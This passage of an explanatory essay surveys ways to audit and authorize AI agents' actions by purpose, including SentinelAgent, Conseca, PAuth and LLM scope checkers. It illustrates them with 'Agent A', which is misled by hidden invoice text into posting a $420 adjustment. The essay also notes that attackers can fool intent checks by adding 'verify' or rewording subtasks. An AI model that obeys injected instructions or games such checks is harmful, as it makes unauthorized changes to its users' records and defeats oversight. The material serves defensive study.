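In the paper's example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays, and may send records there only for treatment. The physician can diagnose 90% of X-rays immediately. The other 10% need the practice's analysis, which leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis scores 12 and every other step scores 0. With γ at 0.9, the values are:

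| State | Action | Value for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray | Diagnose now | 12 |
| Clear X-ray | Send the record, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Unclear X-ray | Send the record, then diagnose if possible | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |
| Unclear X-ray | Stop | 0 |

If the physician sent a clear X-ray to the practice, the auditor can refute the claim that this was for treatment, because sending it only delayed the diagnosis. If the X-ray was unclear, the referral fits treatment. But if the physician also profits from each referral, someone who cared only about the money would have sent the same record, so the auditor can't tell which purpose the physician had.

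The general rule compares two sets of behaviour:

```
the log refutes purpose p  ⟺  B(log) ∩ B(p) is empty
```

B(log) contains every behaviour that could have produced the log, and B(p) contains every behaviour that someone planning for purpose p might show. An overlap between the two sets doesn't prove that someone acted for p, because another purpose may explain the same behaviour. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it "practically impossible" to prove that someone acted only for an allowed purpose. Compliance with a ban is easier to verify. If the log doesn't fit any plan for profit, an auditor can conclude that a physician obeyed a rule against acting for profit.

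Records of many patients would reveal more. A physician who wanted only profit would also refer the clear X-rays, and so would send nearly every record instead of about one in ten. (The paper's claim that a single strategy would be optimal for both purposes therefore seems to be mistaken.) But a physician who wanted the money and feared an audit could refer only unclear X-rays, and would leave the same records as an honest colleague.

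### What an auditor would need for Agent A

Whether the two $420 adjustments were correct depends on whether the supplier billed freight twice. If it did, posting the correction makes the ledger match what the company owes. If it didn't, the posting makes the ledger less accurate, and Agent A should have stopped. A log entry with only the amount and the invoice number would look the same in both cases, so an investigator couldn't use it to identify the bad adjustment. The supplier's original freight bill would show whether the charge was duplicated. A reference to the evidence behind each posting would therefore help an investigator more than a longer statement of purpose.

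Suppose hidden text deceives Agent A into believing that the supplier is owed $420, and the agent posts the adjustment to correct the books. By the planning definition, the posting is still for reconciliation. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, a follow-up by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, uses a version of the model in which the planner can't observe the whole state, so an auditor could allow for what the agent knew when judging its purpose. Dana would want to reverse the posting even if the agent's purpose was reconciliation.

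The method is also laborious because somebody has to build a model of the work, including the actions that Agent A could have taken but didn't. The researchers' program took up to 27 seconds to check a simulated log against a model with 1,088 states, and up to 70 minutes with 16,250 states. They acknowledge that the model requires better planning than people can manage. It probably requires better planning than agents can manage too, since an agent that needlessly opened an invoice twice could fail the check even if it was pursuing the stated purpose.

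### What people mean by "for a purpose"

The researchers tested their definition in an online survey. Participants read about a hospital that may share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to treat that patient. In four versions of the story, a case worker shares a record while planning either to treat the patient or to cut costs, and the treatment either succeeds or fails. The researchers excluded 20 of the 207 people who completed the survey for getting basic facts about the stories wrong.

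| Case worker's plan | Did the treatment succeed? | Participants who said the case worker obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% |
| Cut costs | Yes | 24% |
| Cut costs | No | 17% |

The plan mattered far more than the result, which supports the definition. But the stories mentioned plans explicitly, which may have encouraged people to think in terms of plans. They also stated what the case worker was planning, whereas an auditor has to infer it.

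### Matching scopes to a task

A language model can judge whether a request suits a task without anyone first modeling the work. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) propose that a trusted proxy pass Dana's instruction to the authorization server as well as to Agent A. When Agent A asks for a scope, the server compares the request with Dana's own words, so the agent can't justify the request by changing the task description.

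To test this, the researchers collected tools from 12 public MCP servers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 3,168 tasks, with equal numbers needing one, two and three tools. The researchers instructed it to make each task require its tools without asking for them directly. They then simulated appropriate and inappropriate requests. For 80% of the inappropriate ones, they drew another tool from the same server, and for the rest, one from an unrelated server.

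The better of their two checkers used GPT-4o to judge whether each requested tool suited the task. They ran it on their own dataset, ASTRA, and on tasks from Toucan, a public dataset. The wrong-refusal rates below come from the reported recall. The wrong-grant rates are estimated from the reported precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of appropriate and inappropriate requests, an assumption consistent with the reported accuracy.

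| Tools the task needs | ASTRA: wrongly refused | ASTRA: wrongly granted | Toucan: wrongly refused | Toucan: wrongly granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 7% | 0% | about 19% |
| 2 | 18% | about 10% | 12% | about 23% |
| 3 | 43% | about 13% | 14% | about 22% |

Errors also accumulate over a task, because refusing one necessary tool may be enough to stop the work. The rate of wrong refusals reached 78% for whole tasks that needed three tools, close to the 81% expected if the checker's errors on each tool were independent.

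The other checker used a model to describe the ideal tool for the task, then measured how closely the available tools resembled that description. On single-tool tasks in ASTRA, it granted almost no wrong requests but refused 45% of the right ones.

El Helou and colleagues attribute the lower refusal rate on Toucan's three-tool tasks to the fact that many of the tasks read like lists of actions. Dana could reduce refusals by listing every step, but she is using an agent partly to avoid doing that. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these rates are probably out of date. But even a better model might struggle if it sees only the task and one tool and has to guess which route the agent will take.

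The same researchers wrote the data and the checkers, and they drew the inappropriate requests at random, whereas a hostile agent would choose the most plausible tool. The checker also reads tool descriptions, so whoever writes those could mislead it. Text hidden in an invoice wouldn't reach the checker unless Dana pasted the invoice into her request. But the checker could reasonably approve "adjustments.write" for the reconciliation, and Agent A could then use that scope for either $420 adjustment.

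### SentinelAgent's check on intent

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, combines a check on intent with stricter rules about what agents may do. A central service enforces seven properties whenever one agent delegates to another or uses a tool:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Authority | Each delegation may only narrow what the next agent can do |
| Intent | The subtask must be consistent with the user's instruction |
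| Policy | Rules from the first grant stay in force |
| Reconstruction | An investigator can trace an action back to the user |
| Containment | Revocation limits how much an agent can do after a violation |
| Actions | The agent may make only the calls on a list |
| Outputs | The agent may return only certain types of output |

Intent is the only one that requires judging meaning. The service first looks for suspicious words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then checks whether the subtask contradicts the instruction. Even if the model finds a contradiction, the service allows the subtask if the text contains an ordinary work word, such as "verify", and no suspicious words. This exception reduces false alarms, but an attacker who knew about it could exploit it by adding "verify".

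Patil's benchmark has 516 scenarios set in US government work, 150 of them attacks and 366 harmless. None of the configurations blocked any of the harmless scenarios.

| Checks in use | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Intent, with a standard model | 13.3% |
| Intent, with a model trained on 190 examples | 88.3% |
| Actions only | 86.7% |
| Outputs only | 13.3% |
| Actions and outputs | 100% |
| Intent, actions and outputs | 100% |

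The deterministic checks on actions and outputs caught everything without the intent check. The 88.3% is also doubtful as a benchmark result, because no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage. Patil reports the same figure for a separate test on the training examples, so it probably came from that test.

When attackers carefully reworded their subtasks, the intent check caught only 3 of 23 (13%). The checks on actions and outputs stopped the other 20. Patil also lists eight descriptions with both a harmless and a harmful reading. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean supporting the community or selling the data to insurers. As with the unclear X-ray, the available evidence fits both purposes.

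The perfect score for the fixed rules is weak evidence that they would stop other attacks. Patil, the paper's only author, wrote both the benchmark and the defence, and each attack involved either a forbidden call or a forbidden type of output. The simulation used labels instead of actual output content. The bad $420 adjustment would use a permitted call and could return an ordinary receipt, in which case it would pass both checks. Patil acknowledges that the list of calls can't detect malicious use of a permitted call.

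### Writing the rules before reading the invoices

A language model can also write rules for ordinary code to enforce. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposes a system called Conseca that generates a new policy for each task. For Dana's reconciliation, it would work like this:

1. Dana gives her instruction.
2. A language model reads the instruction and information the company trusts, such as its list of subsidiaries. It doesn't read the invoices.
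3. The model writes a policy that allows the actions it considers harmless for this purpose and restricts all others.
4. Agent A starts work, and ordinary code checks each of its calls against the policy.

The policy might read:

```
allow read_invoice     if invoice.quarter = "2026-Q3"
allow post_adjustment  if invoice.quarter = "2026-Q3" and amount < 500
refuse everything else
```

Text hidden in an invoice can't change these rules, because the model finishes writing them before Agent A opens the first invoice. The model could still misunderstand Dana, but she could read the policy and correct it. The policy also treats both $420 adjustments alike, because the model wrote it without seeing the invoices.

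Some later systems try to account for what the agent learns, and others prepare rules even earlier:

- CSAgent, from *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025), uses rules that developers or their tools write in advance for different user intents. People can review the rules at leisure, but an unusual request may not fit any of them.
- Progent, as *Sapien* (2026) describes it, returns the result of every tool call to a language model, which rewrites the rules. This lets the rules adapt, but it also exposes the model to text hidden in an invoice. Zhou and Zhang note that Progent requires approval before the rules can expand.
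- *Sapien* itself generates the policy from the user's instruction, but lets the rules depend on earlier steps.

A rule of the last kind could separate the two adjustments:

```
allow post_adjustment if
    agent has read the invoice and the original freight bill
    and amount = freight on the invoice − freight on the original bill
```

The model could write this rule without knowing the amount in advance. The rule would allow the correction for duplicate freight and refuse a $420 posting that matched no difference. But a person or the model would have to foresee freight errors before the work began, and other kinds of correction would need their own rules. The rule would also fail if an attacker could forge the freight bill.

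In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues treat the user's instruction as authorization for only the operations it implies. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which describes the same system, gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". No fixed scope can express that limit, because the amount depends on the balance. In the researchers' tests, ordinary OAuth permissions let through calls that the user's task didn't imply. This is evidence of a weakness in OAuth, but it doesn't measure how well PAuth would resist an attacker. The approach seems better suited to a bank transfer than to "reconcile Q3 invoices", which doesn't specify which operations are necessary.

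### When the delegating agent chooses the limits

*From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent that delegates work was trained to choose narrower permissions. In the paper's case study, a main agent has to decide whether evidence justifies a reported boundary change. It assigns satellite images to one helper, survey measurements to another and a legal definition to a third. The trained model gave each helper a narrower set of tools and files than the original model did, and still completed the task.

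This would limit the damage if one helper went wrong, but it isn't an independent check. The main agent chooses the helpers' permissions, and hidden text could mislead it. The case study didn't test this possibility because it involved an ordinary task, not an attack.

### Facts and instructions in the same invoice

Agent A has to use information from invoices, so a checker can't reject every action that an invoice influenced. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from information that can authorize one. Agent A may use an invoice to find out how much freight the supplier charged, but the sentence "credit this supplier $420" in that invoice doesn't give the agent permission to issue the credit. Surapani and colleagues similarly propose that each check consider whose authority the agent has and where the content that prompted the action came from.

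ToolFence, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, already checks where sensitive values in a tool call come from, so it could refuse an amount from an unapproved source. An attacker might respond by falsifying the freight charge instead of adding an instruction. The amount would then come from the expected part of the invoice, and only a comparison with independent evidence would expose the false charge.

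Zhou and Zhang also recommend that tests examine which unauthorized effects remain possible, as well as what the agent did. Agent A might ignore every malicious invoice in a test but still have permission to post the adjustments described in them, a risk that a count of successful attacks would miss.

### The experiments' answers to the five questions

1. Which software is acting? SentinelAgent registers each agent and names the sender and recipient of each delegation. Most of the other checks concentrate on what the agent asks to do.
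2. For whom is it acting? SentinelAgent's chain starts with a human user. The proxy that El Helou and colleagues propose records the original request, which may come from a person or another agent.
3. What may it do, and to which resource? A generated policy can include the quarter and the $500 limit. A rule that depends on earlier steps could also tie the amount to a freight bill.
4. Through what chain did its authority come? SentinelAgent links each delegation to the previous one with a hash. El Helou and colleagues leave longer chains to future work.
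5. Why was the agent created, and is that task still live? The user's instruction gives the task, but not necessarily the reason for creating the agent. A check can expose some actions that don't fit the task, but it can rarely prove that an action served it. PAuth and the design by El Helou and colleagues end permissions with the task, though software would still have to recognise when an open-ended reconciliation was finished.
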